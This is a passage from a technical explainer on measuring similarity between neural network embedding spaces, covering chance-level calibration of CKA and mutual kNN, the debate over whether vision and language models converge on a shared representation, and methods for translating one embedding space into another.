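2. XᵀX, divided by n − 1, has d diagonal entries close to 1 and nearly d² other entries with an average square of 1/(n − 1). The squares add up to about d + d²/(n − 1), and YᵀY gives the same total.
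3. CKA is roughly the first total divided by the second:

chance CKA ≈ [d²/(n − 1)] / [d + d²/(n − 1)] = d / (n − 1 + d)

With 768 coordinates and 1,024 items, this is 768/1,791, or about 0.43. A CKA of 0.43 between two models might look like moderate agreement, yet pure noise can produce it. More items help and longer vectors hurt:

| Coordinates | Chance CKA, 1,024 items | Chance CKA, 10,000 items |
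|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

If the two spaces have different widths, the chance level is the geometric mean of the chance levels for each width. For spaces with 768 and 4,096 coordinates, compared on 1,024 items, it is about 0.59.

Real embeddings usually have a lower chance level than the table suggests, because they vary much more along some directions than others. The chance level depends on the effective number of dimensions. One measure of this is the participation ratio, which Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, define as the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. If all 768 variances are equal, the ratio is 768. When the variances are unequal, the participation ratio replaces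 d in the calculation. A 768-coordinate space with a ratio of 50 would have a chance CKA of about 0.05 with 1,024 items.

The width effect still appears in real models. Gröger and colleagues compared image encoders within two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, whose members differ mainly in width. They kept the number of images at 1,024 and found that the score needed to beat chance rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88).

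The inflation comes from comparing each item with itself. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each item has a large dot product with itself and small ones with everything else. This is true of both spaces, so their dot-product matrices agree along the diagonal even if they agree nowhere else. RSA leaves out the diagonal, and its chance level stayed near zero in Gröger and colleagues' tests. Debiased versions of CKA set the diagonal to zero and make smaller corrections.

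Width also inflates CKA when the similarity is real. Suppose each coordinate of X has a correlation of 0.5 with the matching coordinate of Y, and all other correlations are zero. With unlimited data, CKA would be 0.5², or 0.25. With 768 coordinates and 1,024 items, it is about 0.57. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of items, CKA approaches 1 as the vectors get wider.

Mutual kNN has a much lower chance level, and one that does not depend on width. If the spaces are unrelated, each of an item's k neighbours in the first space is equally likely to be any of the other n − 1 items in the second. Its chance of being among the k neighbours there is therefore

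k / (n − 1)

With k = 10 and 1,024 items, the chance level of mutual kNN is just under 0.01. A mutual kNN of 0.10 is therefore about ten times the chance level, while a CKA of 0.40 might be no better than chance. In the four-item example, the chance level is 1/3, so even a perfect score is only three times the chance level.

### Why deeper models get higher scores

Researchers often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they commonly compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. For a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model, this is the highest of 768 scores.

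The highest of many scores is high even when all of them are noise. Among 100 independent draws from a bell curve, the largest is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and among 1,000 it is about 3.2. Scores for neighbouring layers are correlated, which makes the effect smaller in practice but doesn't remove it. Gröger and colleagues call this effect the depth confounder. They simulated pairs of unrelated models with between 2 and 128 layers each, and the highest CKA rose with the number of layers.

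The two effects tend to occur together, since deeper models are often also wider. Measured similarity can therefore rise with model size for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Formulas for the chance level depend on assumptions about the data, such as normal distributions. Gröger and colleagues estimate it directly by breaking the link between the two sets of items:

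1. Compute the similarity score s with the correct pairs.
2. Shuffle the items in one space, so that each photo gets a random caption, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. The researchers recommend at least 200 shuffles.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including s, and find the threshold τ that leaves 5% above it. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st lowest of 201 scores.
4. Compute a p-value, (1 + the number of shuffled scores that are at least s) / (K + 1). With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005.
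5. Rescale the score so that anything up to the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

If researchers report the best pair of layers, they also have to calibrate the search for that pair. In each round, they apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recompute the score for all pairs of layers, and keep the highest. They then compare the observed maximum with the maxima from the shuffles. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest result does not work, because selecting the maximum inflates the score again.

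The four-item example is small enough to list all 24 ways of pairing the items, instead of sampling them. The threshold is then the second-highest score:

| Measure | Correct pairing | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN (k = 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.03 |

In both cases the correct pairing scores higher than all 23 others, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. But the calibrated scores differ greatly. Swapping A and B barely changes CKA because both are so far from D in space 2, so a CKA of 0.85 is almost no help in judging whether the close items match.

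Calibration can also recover the true similarity from a score that width has inflated. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the raw score was 0.57 and the chance level was 0.43. Using the chance level as the threshold gives (0.57 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or about 0.25. The 5% threshold is slightly higher, so the calibrated score would be slightly lower. On simulated data, Gröger and colleagues found that their calibrated CKA closely matched an existing debiased version. When they applied calibration to published evidence that vision and language models converge, it removed most of the trend in CKA but left the trend in mutual kNN.

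Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Centered Kernel Distance* that a zero point found by resampling does not correct the bias that comes from having only some of the possible items or neurons. They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. They propose instead the squared distance between the two centred similarity matrices, which omits CKA's normalisation and does have an unbiased estimator. However, this distance has no fixed upper limit and depends on the scale of the vectors. Their objection about bias matters more in neuroscience, where experimenters record a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region, than for embedding models, where researchers have every coordinate and only need to sample the items.

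Shuffling also assumes that the items are interchangeable. Suppose a dataset has ten photos from each of 100 events. Two encoders that recognise only the event would easily beat the shuffled scores, even if their arrangements of the photos within each event were unrelated. Gröger and colleagues suggest restricted shuffles for grouped data. Shuffling only within events, for instance, would test whether the encoders share more than the ability to tell events apart.

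### What a high score leaves open

A high score on one measure does not imply a high score on another. For example, if the three close items in space 2 move to 2.5 (A), 0 (B) and 1 (C) while D stays at 100, CKA between the old and new versions is 0.999, but mutual kNN with k = 1 is 0.25, below the chance level of 1/3. CKA is high mostly because D is far from everything else in both versions, whereas mutual kNN gives each item's neighbours equal weight.

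*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) notes that mutual kNN and CKA differ in two ways. Mutual kNN is local and compares only which items are neighbours, whereas CKA is global and compares numerical values. Either difference could explain a gap between their scores. To separate the two, the paper introduces a measure that is global but compares only which items are connected. It finds the minimum spanning tree in each space, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and counts the links that the two trees share. In the original example, both trees are A–B–C–D, so they share every link and the score is 1.

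They also made versions that require the distances to agree. Each shared neighbour or link gets a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its distance matches in the two spaces after scaling. In the example, the most tolerant of their three main settings would lower the mutual kNN score from 1 to about 0.2. The neighbours are the same, but A and B are about 15 times closer together in space 2, relative to the other distances.

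No measure has proved best for every purpose, and the choice of measure can change a study's findings. Gröger and colleagues cite neuroscience research in which changing the measure changed which models appeared to match the brain best. The benchmark *ReSi* (2024) applies six tests to 24 measures on vision, language and graph models, partly to help researchers choose a measure for a particular domain. It covers only comparisons within one modality, so it offers little guidance on comparing images with text.

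Harvey and colleagues interpret CKA as the agreement between linear readouts from two spaces. Each item gets a random target number, and a linear readout is fitted from each space to predict it, with a penalty on large weights. CKA is the average agreement between the two sets of predictions over many random targets, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. CCA has the same interpretation with a different penalty. Because both scores are averages, two spaces can score high and still agree poorly on the one property a researcher cares about. Procrustes distance is stricter, since a small distance guarantees that the readouts are close on average. Readouts that are close on average guarantee a small Procrustes distance only when the spaces have a low participation ratio.

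A high score also doesn't show that two models behave alike. Suppose four items cover every combination of a = ±1 and b = ±1. One model represents them as (10a, b) and the other as (10a, ab). Their CKA is 0.9999 because the first coordinate, which is identical in both models, accounts for almost all the variance. If each model answers a yes-or-no question using the sign of its second coordinate, they agree on only half the items.

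Models that behave identically can also have a low similarity score. Suppose one model represents each item as (a, b), another represents it as (10a, b), and the second model's next layer divides the first coordinate by 10. The two models' outputs are the same, but their CKA is only 0.71. Including 100 copies of the first coordinate would change CKA as much as multiplying it by 10. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that unequal scaling, duplicated coordinates and redundant features all change raw CKA and RSA scores, so even networks that match exactly in the paper's weaker sense may not score high.

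This also happens in trained networks. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), networks with different architectures learned the same three tasks. Their similarity scores clustered by architecture on both CKA and a version of CCA. Harvey and colleagues say these networks solve a task with similar algorithms despite their different geometry. They also cite work in which geometry depended on incidental factors, such as the order in which a network learned its tasks.

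Klabunde and colleagues conclude that models with similar representations need not behave similarly, and vice versa. The safest inference is from behaviour to representation. If two models give different outputs for the same inputs, and their final layers don't fully explain the difference, then their representations must differ at some earlier layer. A measure that scores every layer as nearly identical has then failed to detect a difference that affects the models' behaviour.

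## Do models of different modalities converge on one representation?

Image models and language models trained separately arrange the same items in partly similar ways, but current evidence doesn't show that they are converging on one representation. Their arrangements match fairly well on broad categories, but much less on the distances between items or on which items are closest to each other in a set of several million. Researchers disagree about how much of the mismatch comes from the models and how much from captions that leave out most of what a photo shows.

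### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different tasks and in different modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, photos and sentences are shadows of the real world.

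Huh and colleagues suggest three causes:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so models trained on many tasks have fewer solutions available.
- **Larger models.** If a best representation exists, large models are more likely to be able to express it, so two large models are more likely to end up with the same one.
- **Simplicity.** A large model can fit the same data in many ways, but deep networks tend towards simple solutions. The researchers suggest that this tendency grows with size.

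They also give a mathematical argument for a simplified world. This world is a sequence of separate events, and each event has exactly one photo and one caption. A contrastive model learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. At its optimum, the dot product of the vectors for a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

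Here P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b at neighbouring moments. Suppose dog scenes and ball scenes each make up 10% of all moments, and 5% of neighbouring pairs consist of a dog scene and a ball scene. Their PMI is log(0.05/0.01) = log 5, or about 1.61. Because every scene has its own photo and its own caption, the photos occur together exactly as often as the captions do. An image model and a text model would therefore learn the same dot products, and their spaces would match except for a rotation.

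The argument fails if captions leave out information. Suppose half the dogs are running and half are asleep, and only the running dogs appear near balls. For images, the PMI of "running dog" and "ball" is log(0.05/0.005) = log 10, or about 2.30, while sleeping dogs never occur near balls. If every caption just says "a dog", the text model has a single PMI of 1.61 for both kinds of dog. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect two models to align only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share.

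### The original evidence

To test the hypothesis across modalities, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models such as DINOv2 and the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other using mutual kNN with k = 10, and kept the highest score.

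Language models that were better at predicting text had higher alignment scores, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP's image encoders, which had learned from captions, scored higher than the other vision models. Language models that aligned more closely with DINOv2 also did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

The highest score was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. This means that on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

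They also compared 78 vision models with one another. Models that did well on more of the 19 classification tasks had representations more similar to each other. However, 61 of the models were convolutional networks, many trained on different sets of real or synthetic images. Differences in training data may therefore partly explain why the weak models' representations varied.

The result also depends on the measure. CKA had shown only a very weak trend toward alignment, even between models of the same modality. Huh and colleagues considered CKA too strict because it depends on the similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They doubted that those similarities need to match across models, so they used mutual kNN instead.

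### Calibrating the scores

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data. They calibrated each score by shuffling the captions, which removes the inflation from wide vectors and from searching many layers. They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
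|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN (k = 10) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend weakened greatly for the global measures but not for the measures of shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only very close items, and it showed no alignment after calibration. The models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

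They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. The name refers to Aristotle's interest in relations between things. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because two spaces with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the converse does not hold. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation.

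The loss of the CKA trend weakens the original case only a little, since Huh and colleagues had already found that trend weak and relied on neighbours instead. The models could also be similar without a trend, because every pair could have a high calibrated CKA that doesn't rise with the strength of the language model.

### Searching a larger collection

An item's nearest neighbours depend on what else is in the collection, or gallery. With only 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger galleries. For DINOv2 and a small OpenLLaMA model, agreement nearly disappeared:

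| Gallery | Mutual kNN, k = 10 | Mutual kNN, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia items | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million web items | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of models of the same modality were far more stable. At k = 1, two OpenLLaMA models had mutual kNN scores between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size tested, and two DINOv2 models scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Mutual kNN scores therefore don't necessarily collapse in a large gallery.

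Koepke and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photo of a car. In a gallery of millions, the image model can find a good match in another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a different good match, a caption about the same model of car in a different pose.

Agreement stayed roughly constant when k grew in proportion to the gallery. At 1% of 15 million items, k is 150,000, so this version of the test measures only whether the models agree about very large groups. Ten neighbours in a gallery of 1,024 are also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original test measured coarse agreement, and that the "local" agreement that survived calibration was coarse too.

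A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose each category contains 1% of the gallery. Both models place all the members of an item's category closest to it, but each model orders those members at random. Ignoring the item itself, the expected scores are:

| Gallery | Items per category | Score at k = 10 | Score at k = 1% of the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
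| 15 million | 150,000 | 0.00007 | 1 |

Models that agreed only on categories would score perfectly in the small gallery and almost zero in the large one. The actual score fell by a factor of only about 17 while the gallery grew by a factor of almost 15,000, so the models must agree on something finer than categories of this size. But some of that agreement may be trivial. In the examples that Koepke and colleagues inspected, most of the matches in large galleries were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

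A defender of convergence could point out that 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level in a gallery of 15 million, whereas 0.135 is only about 14 times chance among 1,024 items. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. The comparison with chance shows that the two spaces are related, but not that they are the same or becoming the same.

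A neighbourhood of k = 10 is therefore local relative to the sample, because the measure ignores the other 99% of items, but coarse relative to the range of images and captions that the models can distinguish. Gröger and colleagues' result supports convergence only on neighbourhoods that are local relative to the sample.

### Newer language models

The upward trend may also have stopped. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 19 language models from the original study, predicting alignment with DINOv2 from benchmark scores. They then applied the line to 36 other models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. A negative R² means that the line did worse than always guessing the newer models' average:

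| Benchmark | What it tests | R² for the newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Maths problems | −1.75 |

On the last four benchmarks, stronger models no longer aligned more closely with DINOv2. Training after the initial text-prediction stage could have caused this, but the linear trend also failed to hold for newer models without such training. With calibrated RSA and CKA, R² was negative on all six benchmarks.

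Gröger and colleagues' upward trend doesn't contradict this, because they tested only the older BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. In the newer work, Koepke and colleagues used the same four DINOv2 image models throughout, and the lack of improvement in the image models could itself limit alignment. They left testing improvements to both sides together for future work. None of the language models they tested is a current frontier system.

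### Several captions for one image

Most tests pair each image with one caption, but an image can have many valid captions and a caption can fit many images. Before Koepke and colleagues removed duplicates from the English Wikipedia data they used, 24.6% of images had more than one caption and 7.1% of captions belonged to more than one image.

This affects mutual kNN even if the models don't change. If a gallery contains 12 pictures generated from each caption, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may all come from the same caption. The text model has only one copy of that caption, so the caption's ten nearest neighbours are all other captions, and the two lists then don't overlap.

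Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of gradually adding images for each caption. Mutual kNN at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. Adding captions for each image had a similar effect. Because CKA and RSA, which are global measures, hardly changed, they treat this drop as a weakness of mutual kNN and not as evidence that the models' representations differ. They argue that the drop in larger galleries is different because same-modality pairs remain stable.

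### Shared links and shared distances

You et al. object to the contrast between local and global measures. The global measures may have lost their trend because they are global, or because, unlike mutual kNN, they depend on distances.

Their spanning-tree overlap, the share of links that the two spaces' minimum spanning trees have in common, can help to separate these explanations because it ignores the lengths of the links. For n items, each tree has n − 1 links. If T_X and T_Y are the two trees,

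overlap = (number of links in both T_X and T_Y) / (n − 1)

With 1,024 items, 200 shared links would give 200/1,023, or about 0.20.

The overlap was above chance after calibration in all 204 pairs of vision and language models, and it generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with mutual kNN was 0.968. You et al. conclude that models share global as well as local relations.

Part of that correlation is built into the measure. If no distances are tied, the minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. One link can serve at most two items, so the 1,024 items need at least 512 such links, which is half of the tree's 1,023. In the earlier four-item example, all three links in the tree A–B–C–D join an item to its nearest neighbour. Spanning-tree overlap is therefore partly a local measure. Comparing only the remaining links, which join groups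 of neighbours, would be a stronger test of global agreement.

To add distances, You and colleagues multiply each shared neighbour or link by the weight

w = exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ)

where d_X and d_Y are the distances in the two spaces, each divided by the 90th percentile of distances in its own space. The setting τ controls strictness. As τ becomes very large, every weight approaches 1 and the measure ignores distances again. The weight falls quickly at small values of τ, even for a 10% mismatch:

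| τ | Weight if distances differ by 10% | Neighbour score retained | Spanning-tree score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The last two columns average the calibrated scores over all 204 pairs. The drop to about 6% is less dramatic than it looks, because at τ = 0.01 even a 1% mismatch reduces a weight to 0.37. The first two rows are roughly what we would expect if the distances for shared neighbours typically differed by 10–20%. Such a difference may still be substantial, because distances in a space with many coordinates often vary little, so 10% can cover much of their range.

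As the distance requirement became stricter, larger models' advantage in alignment shrank at both scales, which is more informative than the drop itself. The two scales differed mainly at the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, where 89.7% of pairs beat chance on neighbours but only 40.2% did on spanning trees. You et al. found a similar pattern when they replaced ordinary distances with distances adjusted to the local shape of the data.

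Gröger and colleagues also found that distances between neighbours don't match, so the two groups agree about much of the evidence. They disagree about whether models share relations beyond neighbourhoods. Both groups used about 1,000 items, so neither tested Koepke and colleagues' objection. Computing the spanning trees in much larger galleries, with same-modality pairs for comparison, would show whether the shared links are as coarse as the shared neighbours seem to be.

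### Do better captions close the gap?

The strongest defence of the Platonic hypothesis is that images and captions are imperfectly paired, which limits any alignment score between vision and language models. A photo shows posture, lighting and background, but a short caption mentions almost none of them, so even perfect models would arrange the photos and captions differently. Comparisons within one modality avoid this problem because two language models receive exactly the same caption. Their stable scores therefore can't show on their own whether models of different modalities converge.

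Huh and colleagues used a language model to shorten detailed captions and found that alignment was higher with the more detailed ones. Their highest alignment score, 0.16, may therefore be low partly because the Wikipedia captions they used were brief.

Koepke and colleagues also used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to write captions of different lengths, from a single sentence to more than 1,000 words. Longer captions improved alignment, but the gains levelled off at 100–250 words. For the original 1,024 images, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82. When they gave a million images captions of about 500 words, mutual kNN was higher than before but still fell as the gallery grew.

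They then compared image-text agreement with the agreement between image models, using 12 language models and photos from ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

| Measure | Image-text agreement as a share of agreement between image models |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA within each class | 77–85% |
| RSA over all photos | 51–58% |

CKA is high because it gives most weight to the directions along which the data vary most. When Koepke and colleagues reduced DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA to three principal directions each, their RSA was 0.75. Restoring the remaining directions lowered it to 0.55. RSA between models of the same modality hardly changed, so the remaining directions contained consistent structure and not just noise. This structure is similar among image models and among language models, but differs between the two groups.

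Koepke and colleagues interpret this as agreement on coarse structure and disagreement on fine detail. The within-class result fits that interpretation less well. Order within a class is the finest structure in the table, yet agreement on it comes closer to the level between image models than agreement on order over all photos does. The overall score used 15 photos from each class, so fewer than one pair in 1,000 came from the same class. It therefore mostly tests distances between unlike things, such as a particular dog and a particular boat, and Huh and colleagues thought these comparisons might not matter.

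Variation among photos of the same class does affect those distances. Image-text RSA rose to 0.79 when the researchers averaged the photos in each class into a single point. But this is indirect evidence about fine detail, and the fall in neighbour agreement in large galleries is more direct evidence.

Long captions also may not remove the limit completely. A 500-word description still omits much of a photo, and averaging hundreds of token vectors into one may blur what it does include. Language models from different families agreed closely on the order within classes, with RSA of 0.94–0.98. This shows that they represent the captions consistently, but the captions may still lack information that an image model uses. Koepke and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by turning an image into text and checking whether another model can reconstruct the image from it.

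### Video and sound

The results for video resemble those for images. Gröger et al. compared four sizes of the video encoder VideoMAE with the same language-model families. After calibration, CKA didn't rise with model ability, and mutual kNN rose only for the two larger video encoders. This suggests that a weak encoder in one modality can limit alignment however good the other model is. You et al. found that neighbours and spanning trees both matched above chance in all 143 video-text pairs they tested. Stricter distance requirements again weakened the agreement and flattened the trend.

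Koepke and colleagues repeated their gallery test with 100,000 videos and 100,000 sound recordings. In both cases, agreement with the language model Gemma 2 9B fell as the gallery grew when k was fixed, but not when k was kept at 1% of the gallery. Stronger language models aligned slightly better with video but no better with sound, possibly because the captions for the recordings were short. The evidence for sound is limited because the test used only one audio encoder.

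Huh and colleagues acknowledged that not all modalities had converged. They noted that robotics, for instance, has no standard way to represent the state of the world, and that systems built for a single narrow task may never need a shared representation. They also suggested that some convergence may occur because researchers tend to build models that imitate people and run well on the same hardware.

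### Platonic, Aristotelian or Umwelt?

Koepke and colleagues replace Plato's cave with the idea of an Umwelt, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick's Umwelt consists largely of differences in heat, and a bat's of echoes. On this account, image and text models have overlapping Umwelten, which share broad categories but organise the details differently. A high cross-modal score would then show that one model's representation can be translated into the other's, not that the two are converging.

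Phillip Isola, senior author on the original paper, defended its explanation in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2026), saying that vision and language models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". This can explain why the models share structure even if they don't match completely, because images and text can capture different parts of the world. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a low alignment score could always mean that the inputs share too little information. To rule this out, researchers would need to estimate how much alignment the shared information allows and then check whether better models approach that limit.

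Some researchers accept that models align but reject the Platonic explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations can't converge on it. It also says that Huh and colleagues don't explain what knowing that distribution would consist of. *Reality and Practice* accepts the findings and the mathematics but points out that the mathematics describes only relations between items and how often they occur together in the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such similarity measures can't settle the separate question of what the representations are about.

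The three accounts lead to different expectations about future models. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, better models with sufficiently detailed inputs should agree on distances as well as neighbours, even in large galleries. The Aristotelian hypothesis requires only that they increasingly agree on neighbours. On the Umwelt account, agreement on fine detail between modalities should level off below the agreement between models of the same modality.

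The results with longer captions and newer language models currently favour the Umwelt account, at least for DINOv2. A fairer test of the Platonic hypothesis would improve the image and language models together, use detailed captions and search a large gallery. Nearly all these scores are averages, so they don't show which items cause the disagreement. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) introduces a measure of how closely vision models agree about a single image, which could help identify the items on which models of different modalities converge.

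## Can one embedding space be translated into another?

Researchers can often translate vectors from one embedding space into another, but the accuracy depends on the models and on how many matching pairs are known in advance. A single rotation maps the embeddings of one CLIP-style model onto those of another, separately trained one fairly well. Translation between text models can work without any known pairs. Matching images to text without known pairs has worked only for small sets of categories.

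A translation maps model A's vector for an item to a vector close to model B's vector for the same item. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of translated vectors whose nearest neighbour in the target space is model B's vector for the same item.

### Fitting a map on known pairs

The simplest method needs items that both models have encoded:

1. Encode the same items with both models, which gives each item a vector x in one space and y in the other.
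2. Subtract each model's average vector.
3. Find the matrix that brings the x vectors closest to their y partners.
4. Apply that matrix to items left out of step 3, and check how close each one lands to its partner.

If step 3 allows any matrix, the resulting linear map can stretch the space. Restricting it to rotations and reflections gives the fit used in Procrustes distance, and the best matrix Q then has an exact formula. The sum of the products yxᵀ over all pairs is a matrix M, which factors as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ only stretches. Removing the stretch gives Q = UVᵀ.

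Suppose two models assign these vectors (already centred):

| | cat | car | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Space B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.28, 0.96) |

Fitting Q on the cat and the car gives a quarter turn, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a). The dog was not used in the fitting, but Q still sends its vector to (−0.28, 0.96), which is exactly the dog's vector in space B.

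Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) ran an early test across modalities in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. They trained a linear map from an image encoder to the input layer of GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, and left both models frozen. They adjusted the map until GPT-J wrote suitable captions for a set of three million captioned images, rather than fitting it to pairs of embeddings.

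When the image encoder had been trained on captions (CLIP) or category labels, GPT-J's captions were about as good as those from systems that also trained the image encoder or added trainable parts to the language model. With BEIT, an encoder trained without any language, the captions often named the wrong animal but still reflected properties such as its size. Good captions are limited evidence of matching geometry, because the map only had to put images where GPT-J could use them, and GPT-J could fill in likely details, such as a sandcastle in a beach scene.

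Restricting the translation to a rotation gives a stricter test. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* used only images to fit a rotation between OpenAI's CLIP and each of three other models: a CLIP trained on different data, SigLIP, and FLAVA. On photos of pets, the average cosine between a translated image vector and its target rose from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. The same rotation also brought the models' caption vectors much closer together. Between CLIP and FLAVA, photos from 10 to 15 breeds were enough to fit the rotation, and one fitted on pets still worked on a data set of everyday objects.

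A short calculation shows why one map can serve both modalities. Let A be the map for images, and let t and t′ be a caption's vectors in the two models. If both models give the same cosines between images and captions, then

(Ax) · t′ = x · t

for every image x. The left side equals x · (Aᵀt′), so if the images vary in every direction, Aᵀt′ = t. For a rotation, Aᵀ undoes A, which means that t′ = At and captions need the same map as images. For a map that doubles the first coordinate of every image, captions would need that coordinate halved. This fits what the researchers found when they tried linear maps and small neural networks: image vectors landed closer to their targets than with a rotation, but caption vectors landed further away.

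The method does use some information from the captions, because it subtracts each model's average caption vector before rotating. According to the paper, this subtraction improved the cosine similarities but made little difference to which category a caption matched.

Translation makes it possible to reuse a probe on another model without labeling new examples. If Q translates model A's vectors into model B's space, a probe with weights w for model A becomes a probe with weights Qw for model B, because (Qw) · (Qx) = w · x. Zhao and Li's concept probe worked well on a second CLIP model after one rotation. A company that replaces its embedding model could also rotate billions of stored vectors instead of encoding every document again. But the tests on CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA mostly concerned categories, so the rotated vectors might still rank very similar documents in the wrong order.

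### Describing items by their similarity to anchors

Anchors are a small set of items that both models have encoded. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, proposed replacing each vector with its cosines to the anchors:

r(x) = [cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_K)]

If the cat and the car in the example above are the anchors, the dog's description is (0.96, 0.28) in both spaces, because a rotation leaves cosines unchanged. A classifier trained on these descriptions from one model can therefore run on descriptions from another without anyone finding the rotation, which researchers call zero-shot stitching. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that this works between networks with different random starts or architectures, and across languages if the anchors are translations of each other.

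The anchors can also be captioned photos. An image encoder then represents a new photo by its cosine similarities with the anchor photos, and a text encoder represents a new caption by its cosine similarities with the anchor captions.

Describing a vector by its cosines with too few anchors loses information. In a space with three coordinates and the anchors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the vectors (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) both get the description (0.6, 0), although they point in very different directions. Moschella and colleagues left open how best to choose the anchors. Descriptions from two spaces match only as closely as the cosines in those spaces do, so using anchors can't remove a real difference between the spaces.

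### Why distances alone can be ambiguous

Without known pairs, two spaces can be compared only by how their items are arranged, and sometimes this isn't enough to match them. For example, a model might place four items at the corners A, B, C and D of a square with sides of length 1 and diagonals of length 1.41. A relabelling that keeps every distance can put A at any of the four corners and B at either corner next to it, which fixes C and D. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 of the 24 possible labellings. If a second model also places the items at the corners of a square, the distances can't show which corner is which.

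If all six distances differ, only one labelling fits. The length of AB identifies the pair A and B, the length of AC identifies the pair A and C, and A is the only item in both pairs. The other items can be identified the same way.

Exact ties between distances are rare in real embeddings, but near-ties cause similar problems. If two distances are 1.00 and 1.03 in one model, and the same distance typically differs by 10% between models, the gap between 1.00 and 1.03 is too small to help translate between the models.

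Gromov-Wasserstein matching looks for the labelling with the smallest total disagreement. In its one-to-one form, it chooses the pairing π that minimises

sum over all pairs i, j of (d_X(i, j) − d_Y(π(i), π(j)))²

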